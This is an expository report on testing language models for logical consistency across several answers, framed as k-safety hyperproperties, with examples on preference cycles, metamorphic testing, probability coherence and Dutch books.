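# Logical consistency across three or more model answers as a k-safety requirement

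## Requirements that no single answer can break

A k-safety property is a requirement on a computer system, any violation of which can be shown with at most k of the system's runs. The idea comes from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. It also applies to language models, because some of their faults appear only when several answers are compared. For example, a model may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or accept P and "if P then Q" but reject Q.

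Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, recorded a preference loop in gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model. They gave it dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car will hit one of two people and the respondent picks which. They presented each pair of people in a separate prompt, repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman and, by a strong margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

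Three items in a loop of this kind form a cyclic triple. Nobody can show that any one of the three choices is the mistake, but no single ranking of the three people produces all of them. Good reasons for each choice would not remove the inconsistency. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, imagine a model that compares targets for a military strike. Hitting target A makes civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B wrecks an ally's tanks, and hitting C destroys a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, and gives a decent moral justification each time. Even so, no numbers u(A), u(B) and u(C) satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so the judgments cannot all come from weighing how wrong each option is.

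A moral dilemma may have no correct ranking, but questions about historical order have correct answers. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models which of two historical figures or works came first. If the answers put A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one of them is false. A reader can tell this without knowing any of the dates, but cannot tell from the three answers alone which one is false.

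### Runs, safety and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) supplied the vocabulary for such requirements in *Hyperproperties*, written with computer security in mind. A run (their word is "trace") is the sequence of states a system goes through, and they treat a system as the set T of all the runs it can produce.

The familiar kind of requirement applies to each run separately. If P is the set of acceptable runs, the system complies when every run in T belongs to P. One example is "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file." This is also a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens, where an observer can detect the violation in finite time and nothing later can remedy it. Once a network write has followed a file read, the run is bad however it continues. "Safety" is a term of logic here and need not involve harm, so "no answer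 contains a semicolon" is a safety property too.

Some requirements can't be checked by judging each run separately. Suppose a service must respond within one second on average over all its runs. Whether one slow response is acceptable then depends on all the other responses. Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs, which may relate runs to one another. Formally, a hyperproperty H is a collection of sets of runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies H if T is in H.

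A k-safety property is a hyperproperty in which the bad thing is a set of at most k finite runs. Precisely, whenever a system T violates H, there is a set M of at most k finite runs such that

M ≤ T, and for every system T′: if M ≤ T′, then T′ violates H,

where M ≤ T means that each run in M is the opening stretch of some run in T.

The condition on T′ makes a violation final. M ≤ T′ allows T′ to contain any number of further runs and to extend the runs in M to any length. Transitivity, for example, requires a system that ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. Once a tester has three transcripts in which the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, those transcripts violate the requirement no matter how many later questions the model answers perfectly.

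By contrast, no finite set of runs can permanently refute a requirement that the mean response time be under a second, because enough quick responses will bring the mean down however slow the earlier ones were. Similarly, if the supply of questions is endless, enough correct answers later can always make up for earlier mistakes and meet a target such as "correct on 95% of questions". Accuracy over an open-ended stream of questions is therefore a hyperproperty but not a k-safety property for any k.

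*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that escape their sandboxes, points out that a safety statement covers every input and every number of steps. A finite stretch of one run can permanently refute it, but passing every test so far does not establish it. The same is true when a violation involves several runs.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system that satisfies a k-safety property still satisfies it after losing some of its runs. Most language models draw each answer at random from several possible ones. If such a rule holds across all the answers a model could draw, it still holds when an engineer restricts the model to its most likely answers.

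### Examples by number of runs

When k = 1, k-safety is ordinary safety. For a language model, the standard case is "never output X". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats X as a set of forbidden responses and assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever text follows it, so one transcript is enough to show a violation.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) includes two loan rules that differ in how many decisions it takes to break them. A bank may require its credit model to refuse anyone with no income, and a single decision can break that rule. The bank may also require the model to refuse a rejected applicant again if their income falls. Breaking this rule takes two decisions (k = 2), a refusal at the higher income and an approval at the lower one, and either might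 be sensible by itself. Determinism, the requirement that equal questions get equal answers, also has k = 2.

Testing transitivity requires three runs, as does testing a rule about prices from Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. The model estimates what a person would pay for each of two items, and what payment would make the same person indifferent to swapping them. The third figure should equal the difference between the first two.

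Associativity, which requires that f(a, f(b, c)) = f(f(a, b), c), is the usual example for k = 4. D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022) note in *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* that the equation compares four runs of f, two inner and two outer. A model that merges two summaries into one would have this property if merging three summaries gave the same text whether it started with the first two or the last two.

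The value of k can be arbitrarily large. Christakis and colleagues tested a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, where chance affects each flight. They ran it ten times over rough ground and ten times over lower, easier ground, and required at least as many safe landings on the easier ground, so k = 20. Some requirements have no fixed k. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may split a secret into any number of shares and must never reveal all the shares of one splitting. Every violation is a finite set of runs, but no single limit on the number of runs covers every violation.

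### A model as a function from question to answer

To apply this to a language model, one treats the model as a function f that takes a question x and returns an answer f(x). A run is one question with its complete answer, in a fresh session. If a tester instead asked all three comparisons in one conversation, a single run would contain the whole cycle, and "no cycle within a conversation" would be a 1-safety property. The model would also have its earlier answers in context when it gave the later ones, which is a different and probably easier test.

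A model that draws its answers at random is not strictly a function, so it can produce a cyclic triple by chance even if its tendencies follow one consistent ranking. The loop of athlete, executive and old woman appears in rates over many trials, so it does not depend on three unlucky transcripts. A tester can deal with chance by defining f(x) as the model's most likely answer, or as the majority or average over repeated trials.

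Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put rules for such functions into a common format:

P(x₁, …, xₖ) implies Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)).

A consistency rule is a pair of relations, P and Q, such that the answers must satisfy Q whenever the questions satisfy P. The k questions to which a tester applies the rule are a question set. For transitivity, P holds when the three questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?" for some items A, B and C. If ties are ruled out, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six of them match the six ways to rank three items, and Q excludes the other two, which are the two possible cycles.

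Fluri and colleagues also require something the formula doesn't show, which is that whenever P holds of the questions, Q must hold of the correct answers, even if nobody knows them. A rule that meets this condition is sound, and only a sound rule lets us infer from clashing answers that at least one of them is wrong. Their example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. If it answers 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and this could be known years before the tournament.

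Associativity does not quite fit the format. Two of its four questions contain the answers to the other two, so the tester cannot write out all the questions in advance, and Q has to refer to the questions as well as the answers. Sousa and Dillig's notation in *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties* allows for this, though most rules for language models do not need it.

### Where the practice came from

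Sousa and Dillig were concerned with ordinary software. To sort items, Java programmers often write their own comparison function, which takes two items and returns a positive number, a negative number or zero. A valid function must satisfy three rules. Swapping the items must flip the sign (k = 2), "greater than" must be transitive (k = 3), and two items that tie must give results with the same sign when compared with any third item (k = 3).

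Programmers fairly often write comparison functions that order items inconsistently. Sousa and Dillig reprint a function for sorting poker hands from a public help forum. Tracing its code by hand shows that it ranks three kings above a full house of fives and that full house above a pair, but calls three kings and the pair a tie. Programs that sort with it either crash or lose items from their collections. Sousa and Dillig built a tool that either proves that a given function obeys rules such as transitivity or finds a violation.

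Software testers arrived at similar rules while working on a different problem. Marking a program's output requires a correct output to compare it with. For a model's answers, the correct answers are called the answer key, or ground truth. Software engineers call whatever verifies a program's results an oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define the oracle problem as a situation where no oracle exists or using it takes too many resources.

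Ten years before the term "hyperproperty" appeared, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers derive new test cases from old ones and check whether the outputs stand in a known relation. This works even if nobody can verify any single output. In one example, a program finds the shortest path between points x and y in a network and reports its length p. Checking that no shorter path exists is hard in a large network. But one can pick any point v on the reported path and run the program twice more, from x to v and from v to y. The two new distances must add up to p. If the results of the three runs do not satisfy this, the program has a bug.

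Christakis and colleagues combined the two lines of work and applied them to machine learning. They wrote a language for stating k-safety properties of trained models and a tool that tests those properties by Chen's method. They tested 52 pairings of a property with a model, using eight small models that included two credit scorers, an image classifier and the spacecraft lander, and the tool found violations in 33. The researchers chose properties they thought reasonable, but not all of them are strictly sound, so a violation does not always prove that a model gave a wrong answer.

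Fluri and colleagues study systems for which no amount of money would buy a set of correct answers. A chess program that plays better than any human evaluates positions that no human can evaluate reliably. A forecast has no correct answer until the event has happened or failed to happen. In law, no one can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend once a judge jails the suspect, and people may disagree about the right decision even when they know all the facts. Evaluators can still apply a consistency rule in each of these settings because they need only the questions and the model's answers.

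Lin and colleagues built a score for the share of a model's comparisons that conflict with a consistent order. If the tester supplies the true order as an answer key, the score is the model's error rate. Without a key, any consistent order will do, and the score counts only the model's conflicts with itself.

The value of such rules for language models depends on how often models break them, and on whether following them can serve as a specification (a statement of what the model must do) when nobody can check the answers. Lin and colleagues give a simple reason to doubt that it can. A model could place every country on Earth at the North Pole and give each an area of one square meter, and its answers would still be consistent with each other.

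## Writing rules for yes-or-no answers and counting the answers each needs

A tester writes a consistency rule by specifying a set of questions and the combinations of answers that break the rule. The table does this for the basic rules and gives k for each. The model answers "A or B?" by picking an item. For a claim such as P, it answers yes to accept the claim or no to reject it.

| Rule | Questions, in order | Answers that break it | k |
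|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | "A or B?", "B or A?" | a different item each time | 2 |
| Transitivity | "A or B?", "B or C?", "A or C?" | A, B, C or B, C, A | 3 |
| Negation pair | P, not-P | two yeses or two noes | 2 |
| Exactly one of n outcomes | each outcome in turn | two yeses, or n noes | n |
| Closure under implication, where people have established that P implies Q | P, Q | yes, no | 2 |
| Closure under implication, where the model is also asked | P, "if P then Q", Q | yes, yes, no | 3 |

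A transitivity test can be worthless without the swap rule, which *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls commutativity. Language models are prone to position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it stands in the prompt. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?", it picks A, B and A, which fits the ranking A, B, C, so it passes every test worded this way without comparing anything. If the last question is "C or A?" instead, the same model picks C and fails every time. The model breaks the swap rule under either wording, because its choice changes when the options are swapped.

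Checking a statement against its negation takes two answers, but larger rules that involve negation can need more. Suppose five candidates stand in an election, exactly one will win, and the tester asks whether each candidate will win. Two yeses are enough to break the rule. If the model says no to all of them, the tester needs all five answers to show the inconsistency, because the fifth candidate could still win after any four noes.

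Negation also matters when a model denies a conclusion. A model that accepts P and "if P then Q" but answers no to Q has in effect accepted not-Q, and these three claims cannot all be true. If people have already established the implication, the tester need not ask about it, and k falls from three to two. In the World Cup example, a yes to "Will Argentina win?" is inconsistent with a no to "Will Argentina get through the group?"

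The two-answer version is only as reliable as the tester's belief that P implies Q. The three-answer version asks the model whether P implies Q, so it relies only on logic and works on subjects the tester knows nothing about. However, when the three answers are inconsistent, the wrong one may be the answer about the implication.

It can be hard to say what counts as established. In *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, Song, Son and Lee (2025) built inconsistent sets of sentences from logical templates. In one set, P is that a couple is walking hand in hand, Q is that a couple is walking together, and the three claims are "if P then Q", not-Q, and "P or Q". By logical form alone, the contradiction requires all three claims. But anyone who understands the words already knows that P implies Q, so not-Q and "P or Q" contradict each other on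 their own.

### Faults that pairs of answers cannot show

Tools that look for contradictions in text often compare claims two at a time. Song and colleagues' simplest example of a contradiction this misses has three claims: a train arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

Claims like these form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that they cannot all be true together, but removing any one leaves claims that can. If a model accepts every claim in such a set of k claims, showing the inconsistency requires all k answers.

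Such sets exist in every size from two up. Take claims p₁ to pₘ, let each imply the next, and deny the last:

p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃, …, pₘ₋₁ → pₘ, not-pₘ.

That makes m + 1 claims: the starting claim, m − 1 implications and the denial. They cannot all be true, because p₁ and the implications yield p₂, then p₃, and so on up to pₘ. But any m of them can be true:

- Without p₁, let every p be false.
- Without not-pₘ, let every p be true.
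- Without pᵢ → pᵢ₊₁, let p₁ to pᵢ be true and the rest false. All the other implications then run from true to true or from false to false.

With m = 1 the chain is a negation pair, and with m = 2 it is closure under implication. With m = 9 a tester needs all ten answers to find the fault, because any nine of them are consistent. So for every k there is a fault that a tester cannot find from k − 1 answers.

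*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a different construction to prove that checking pairs of claims is not enough. In everyday terms, four lectures take place in three rooms, and for each of the six pairs of lectures there is a claim that the two are in different rooms. Any two of these claims can both be true, but all six together would require four rooms. The same holds for N lectures and N − 1 rooms whenever N is at least three.

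In this example, any five of the six claims can be true together, because the two lectures in the omitted pair can share a room. Checks on groups of three, four or five claims would therefore miss the inconsistency too. Checking a hundred claims in pairs also takes 4,950 checks, and finding every pair consistent would still not show that all hundred can be true together.

Their parity example is harder still. Suppose some senators sit around a table, and each has voted yes or no. For each senator there is one claim, either that the next senator voted the same way or that the next senator voted the opposite way. Going once around the table must lead back to the starting vote, so the claims can all be true only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any single claim from "same" to "opposite" therefore changes whether they can all be true. A tester who has read all the claims but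 one cannot tell whether the set is consistent.

These constructions show that larger conflicts can happen, though such conflicts may be rare in practice. He and colleagues tested QXR, their method for removing conflicting claims, partly on claims from the fact-checking collection VitaminC. In that test, every conflict they planted was between just two claims.

A tester can also shorten a long fault by asking about the steps in between. Suppose a model accepts p₁ and every implication in the chain but rejects pₘ. If the tester then asks about p₂ through pₘ₋₁ and the model answers yes or no each time, the answers start at yes and end at no, so somewhere the model accepts pᵢ and rejects pᵢ₊₁. Those two answers and its yes to pᵢ → pᵢ₊₁ break the three-answer rule. Similarly, if the model has to say how each senator voted, at least one of its claims about neighbors will conflict with the two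 votes it describes.

Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, hoped to detect a conflict among three claims from ratings of pairs. The claims were that the Earth is flat, that the Earth has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. The researchers had two versions of ChatGPT rate the consistency of each pair from 0 to 10, a hundred times. Both versions sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the Earth is flat". One explanation for a rating of 5 was that the two claims together might imply that the Earth has a red sky.

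The pair is consistent, so its low rating is a mistake, though Huntsman and colleagues take the rating to show that the conflict is detectable. Presumably the model supplied the missing claim from background knowledge about the sky, which would not work for a claim that is not common knowledge.

### Why triples are enough for a complete ranking

Rankings are easier to check than implications. If a tester compares every pair of items and allows no ties, answers that contain a cycle of any length also contain a cycle of three items.

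To prove this, take the shortest cycle in the answers, in which the model ranked x₁ over x₂, x₂ over x₃, and so on up to xᵣ over x₁, and suppose that r is more than three. The tester has also compared x₁ with x₃. If the model ranked x₃ over x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three. If it ranked x₁ over x₃, leaving out x₂ gives a cycle of r − 1 items. Either cycle would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible, so r must be three. Therefore, if no triple is cyclic, there is no cycle, and a single ranking fits every answer.

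The proof uses the comparison of x₁ with x₃, so it fails when comparisons are missing. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of four items. Suppose the model ranks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but has not been asked to compare A with C or B with D. Every group of three items then lacks a comparison, so no check on triples can fail, even though the answers don't fit any ranking.

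Asking another question reveals the fault here too. If the model answers "A or C?" with A, then A, C and D form a cyclic triple. If it answers C, then A, B and C do. Liu and colleagues instead avoid the problem by sampling groups of K items and looking for cycles of any length within each group.

### A rule as code

NOMOS, a language by Christakis and colleagues, lets a tester write a rule that a computer can run. Lines beginning with "requires" state the relation P among the questions, and lines beginning with "ensures" state the relation Q among the answers. Ordinary Python code between them calls the model.

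The rule below is one of theirs, with more descriptive names. It applies to models trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, to predict whether someone's risk of reoffending is low, medium or high. If the same person had committed more felonies, the predicted risk must not be lower. Checking this takes two predictions, so k = 2.

```
input person;
var felonies := getFeat(person, 1);
var more := felonies + randInt(1, 10);
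var changed := setFeat(person, 1, more);
requires more <= 20;
output risk_before;
output risk_after;
{
  risk_before = predict(person)
  risk_after = predict(changed)
}
ensures risk_before <= risk_after;
```

From this, Christakis and colleagues' software generates a test program. The program picks a person at random, adds between one and ten felonies, discards the case if the total is above 20, and otherwise compares the two predictions. They ran 5,000 such cases for each rule.

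Across the models for reoffending and for credit, six rules had no violations, but four of those six concerned a fact about the person that hardly ever affected the model's prediction. Passing those four meant little, because a model whose predictions don't depend on felonies, for example, can't break a rule about them.

Transitivity can be written in the same form. The next rule is this report's own example, not one of Christakis and colleagues'. The tester would have to supply the function `prefers(x, y)`, which asks the model "x or y?" in a fresh session and returns true if the model picks x.

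```
input a;
input b;
input c;
requires !(a == b) && !(b == c) && !(a == c);
output ab;
output bc;
output ac;
{
  ab = prefers(a, b)
  bc = prefers(b, c)
  ac = prefers(a, c)
}
ensures (ab && bc) ==> ac;
ensures (!ab && !bc) ==> !ac;
```

Each "ensures" line excludes one of the two possible cycles. With only the first line, the program would pass a model that ranks B over A, C over B and A over C. A model that always picks the first option passes both lines because `prefers` always names x first, so the tester should also run the swap rule.

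### When a rule is sound

The wording of the questions can make any rule in the table unsound, so that correct answers break it.

Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that letting a judge answer "equal" adds five possible patterns of three comparisons. Three are consistent: all the items tie, two tie and the third beats both, or two tie and the third loses to both. The other two are inconsistent: A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C, or A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

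The pattern with two ties is inconsistent only if "equal" means exactly equal. If it means "too close to call", correct answers can break the rule, because A may be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, and the two small differences may add up to a noticeable one.

Liu and colleagues' tests do not allow ties. If three items are equally good, the model has to choose arbitrarily, and its choices sometimes form a cycle that is not evidence about its judgment.

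The standard of comparison may also shift between questions. *Inconsistency indices*, which measure how far a set of comparisons departs from a ranking, have the same problem in sport. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) mentions that results can form a cycle because the players' strength varies during a tournament. A model asked which of two essays is better may judge by clarity in one comparison and by accuracy in the next, and each answer may be correct by its own standard. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happens when models reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning may introduce a different standard each time. Naming the criterion helps, as when Liu and colleagues ask which of two summaries is more coherent.

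Negation pairs are unreliable when it is unclear what "not" applies to. "All the senators did not vote" can mean that none voted or that some didn't. If it means that none voted, then it and "All the senators voted" can both be false. "It is not the case that all the senators voted" avoids the problem.

Opposites can cause the same trouble. Liu and colleagues treat "worse" as the negation of "better". For events in a story, they ask whether one event happened later than another, and then whether it happened earlier. If the events happened at the same time, the correct answer to both questions is no, which their rule would count as a violation.

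Generalizations need similar care. "Flat planets have red skies" contradicts a flat Earth with a blue sky only if it means that all flat planets have red skies. If it is a loose generalization like "birds fly", the Earth could be an exception. Huntsman and colleagues suggest that the unstated "all" may be why such claims are difficult for language models.

Some questions presuppose something false. There are no cities on the Moon, so a model may reasonably say no to both "The Moon's largest city has a port" and "The Moon's largest city has no port". The rule about outcomes can fail in the same way, because five noes for five candidates could all be correct if the authorities cancel the election.

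The rules change again if the model may answer "cannot be determined". A model that knows only that the train arrives at 8 or at 9 should give this answer when asked about each time, so a rule that requires a yes to one of them is no longer sound. A tester can still forbid the model from answering yes to both a question and its negation, or no to both.

Closure under implication is a sound rule if a yes means that a given text establishes the claim, because a text that establishes both P and "P implies Q" also establishes Q. The rule can fail if a yes means only that the claim is probable, since several probable premises can lead to an improbable conclusion, as in the lottery paradox.

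### Must "better than" be transitive?

Transitivity is a safe rule for questions about which of two events came first, because each event has one place in time. Philosophers disagree about whether "better than" is also transitive. If it isn't, a model's moral judgments may all be correct even when they form a cycle.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, sets out a kind of argument against transitivity that he credits to Stuart Rachels. He asks audiences two questions:

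- Is it better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long?
- In a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month, is it better to add two years of torture that one later forgets, or one more bite a month?

Temkin estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter pain and the extra bite. But a series of small steps leads from the torture to the extra bite, each making the pain slightly milder but much longer. Anyone who prefers the shorter pain must say that every step makes things worse. If "better than" is transitive, the torture must then be better than the extra bite, which almost everyone denies.

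On what Temkin calls the Essentially Comparative View, how good an outcome is depends partly on what we compare it with. Duration might matter a great deal when we compare two similar pains, and hardly at all when we compare torture with an itch. The standard of comparison shifts here too, but in this case the shift may be correct.

Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that three attractive principles cannot all be true, and he does not know which to give up. The principles are that "better than" is transitive, that a much longer pain is worse than a slightly stronger one, and that a mild pain of almost any length is better than a long period of severe pain.

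Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the argument is invalid. According to *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, they regard it as a version of the paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. The pain could keep getting milder by ever smaller amounts and never become as mild as a mosquito bite.

The argument therefore needs a finite series that reaches the mild pain. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel, 2018) describes a series of 26 pains that starts with a year of agony and doubles in duration at each step, ending with a mild pain that lasts 2²⁵ years, or about 34 million. This meets the objection, although with only 25 drops in intensity, some may be too large for a doubling in duration to outweigh.

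Other defenders of transitivity appeal to the meaning of comparatives. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) consider someone who says the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but denies that the soup is better than the dessert. This sounds much like a contradiction, and they think the same pattern holds for every adjective that comes in degrees, such as "flat" or "silly". Nebel reports that Temkin replies to such arguments by saying that "better than" may have one sense that is transitive by definition, but also has another that matters for ethics and need not be transitive.

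Nebel has an argument that does not assume transitivity, only that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to each of the 26 pains and supposes that this exactly makes up for the year of agony, so that the life with the agony is neutral overall. As the pains get longer, the lives seem to get worse, and the life with the fourth pain, say, is bad. All the later lives are then bad too, including the one with 34 million years of mild pain. But people who accept Temkin's comparisons think the life with the agony is worse than the life with the mild pain. So the life with the agony must also be bad, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

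Nebel concludes that at least one of the comparisons is false. He tentatively likens the series to the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Each step looks right, but they can't all be right. If he is correct, a cycle of moral judgments always contains a mistake, even when nobody can find it.

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail even if an option's value stays the same whatever it is compared with, as long as value has several dimensions that do not simply add up. Suppose three job candidates rank A, B, C for skill, B, C, A for experience and C, A, B for reliability. An employer who compares two candidates at a time and prefers the one ahead on at least two of these qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that applied this fixed standard perfectly would fail the transitivity test.

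A developer may still have good reason to require transitivity, since, as Temkin points out, much everyday choice depends on it. A buyer can choose among seven cars by making six head-to-head comparisons and dropping the loser each time, but this makes sense only if no dropped car could have beaten the eventual winner. A model that chooses among many options this way needs to be transitive for the same reason. If its judgments about what is better overall form a cycle, its choice can depend on the order of the comparisons. The cycle shows that at least one of those judgments is wrong only if "better than" is transitive, which is disputed.

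## Writing rules for probabilities and noisy choices

Closure under implication is too strict if a yes means only that a claim is very probable. A model can then break the rule even though it gives every claim the right probability.

*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes the best-known example, by the philosopher Henry Kyburg. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 has a 0.999999 chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept that it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. Together, these million claims imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will.

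Makinson found a similar puzzle in 1964. In the preface to a mathematics textbook, the author wrote that errors must remain somewhere in the book. The author therefore believed each statement in the book, but also believed that at least one was false. Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Kyburg concluded that accepting each of two claims need not commit anyone to accepting that both are true.

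Kyburg objected to avoiding the paradoxes by accepting only what is certain, because this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, blames the paradoxes on the habit of sorting claims into believed, disbelieved and neither. Suppose one sailor is almost certain that there will be no storm, a second thinks this slightly more likely than not, and a third slightly less likely than not. If believing something means finding it more likely than not, the first two share a belief that the third lacks. But the first takes the boat out and the second does not, and the second has much more in common with the third.

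### Uncertainties add up

Edgington gives a rule that can replace closure. Call the uncertainty u of a claim one minus its probability. If premises A₁ to Aₙ together imply a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. Edgington, who credits the rule to the philosopher Ernest Adams, illustrates it with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7, just as two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 must both be true with probability at least 0.7.

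If three premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.15, so a conclusion that follows from them must have a probability of at least 0.85. A model that accepts claims at 0.9 and above could correctly accept all three premises and decline to accept the conclusion.

*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, by Adams and Levine, proves that no better guarantee is possible when the conclusion depends on every premise. In the worst case, no two premises are false together, so each is false in a separate 5% of the possibilities. If the errors are independent, all three premises are true with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, which is hardly better than the guaranteed 0.85. With twenty premises, the guarantee falls to zero, while independence would still give 36%. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively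 deductive" if it is logically valid but its conclusion is probable only on the assumption that errors are independent.

The guarantee is stronger when a conclusion doesn't need every premise. In Adams and Levine's example, 629 of 1,000 people say in a telephone survey that they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being false. The rule then guarantees nothing about the claim that exactly 629 are Democrats, because that claim depends on all 1,000 reports. But "at least 600 are Democrats" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are false. On average, about 6.3 of the 629 are false, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.3/30, or 21%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

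The sum rule also shows when a clash between yes-or-no answers is serious. If k claims cannot all be true, their uncertainties add up to at least 1, so their probabilities add up to at most k − 1 and cannot all exceed 1 − 1/k. For example, a model that accepts P and "if P then Q" but rejects Q has inconsistent probabilities if it is more than two-thirds confident of each answer.

In the lottery, the million claims about losing tickets and the claim that some ticket will win form a minimal inconsistent set with k = 1,000,001. Their probabilities add up to exactly 1,000,000, the most the rule allows. Makinson would tolerate a known inconsistency if even the smallest set of inconsistent beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would have serious drawbacks. For small k, an inconsistency between confident answers is still good evidence of a fault.

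Closure is still sound for a single premise. If P implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P, so a model that accepts everything above some fixed probability will accept Q whenever it accepts P.

### Ten rules for forecasts

If the model states probabilities, a tester can directly check whether they obey the laws of probability, a property called probabilistic coherence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such checks. The model answers each question separately. F(P) is its forecast for P, and F(Q given P) is its forecast for Q assuming P happens.

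| Check | Requirement | Forecasts related |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not-P) = 1 | 2 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q are equivalent) | F(P) = F(Q) | 2 |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 2 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 3 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 3 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 3 |
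| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 3 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) | 4 |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 4 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(Q) × F(P given Q) + (1 − F(Q)) × F(P given not-Q) | 4 |

The lower limit in "And" is the sum rule for two premises. "ExpEvidence" requires the forecast for P to be a weighted average of the forecasts for P if Q is true and if Q is false. In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, P is that the space industry's yearly revenue passes $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Q is that the Democrats win the House in the 2026 midterms.

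Some checks are stricter than others. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten and fails only "But", "Cond" and "CondCond". It fails "Cond", for instance, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

### Dutch books

The usual argument for these rules starts with a forecaster that will buy or sell bets at prices equal to its probabilities. A ticket that pays $1 if P happens costs F(P). Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not-P. An opponent can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.10 and must pay out exactly $1, gaining $0.10 whether or not P happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. If the prices were all correct, every bet would break even on average, and no combination of bets could win every time. A Dutch book therefore shows that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one.

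The same method finds faults that show up only when three answers are compared. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B given A 0.6, and "A and B" 0.45. Any two of these figures are compatible, but all three are not, because the first two imply that "A and B" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The opponent can make the three bets below. The forecaster refunds the bet on B given A if A does not happen.

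| The opponent's bet | A and B happen | Only A happens | A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells an "A and B" ticket for $0.45 | −0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Buys a "B given A" ticket for $0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Buys six-tenths of an "A" ticket for $0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

### Measuring the size of a violation

If prices were fixed, the opponent could repeat these bets forever and make unlimited profit from any inconsistency, however small. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric is instead based on a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from x to y earns log y − log x if the claim turns out true, and log(1 − y) − log(1 − x) if it turns out false, using natural logarithms. The metric is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

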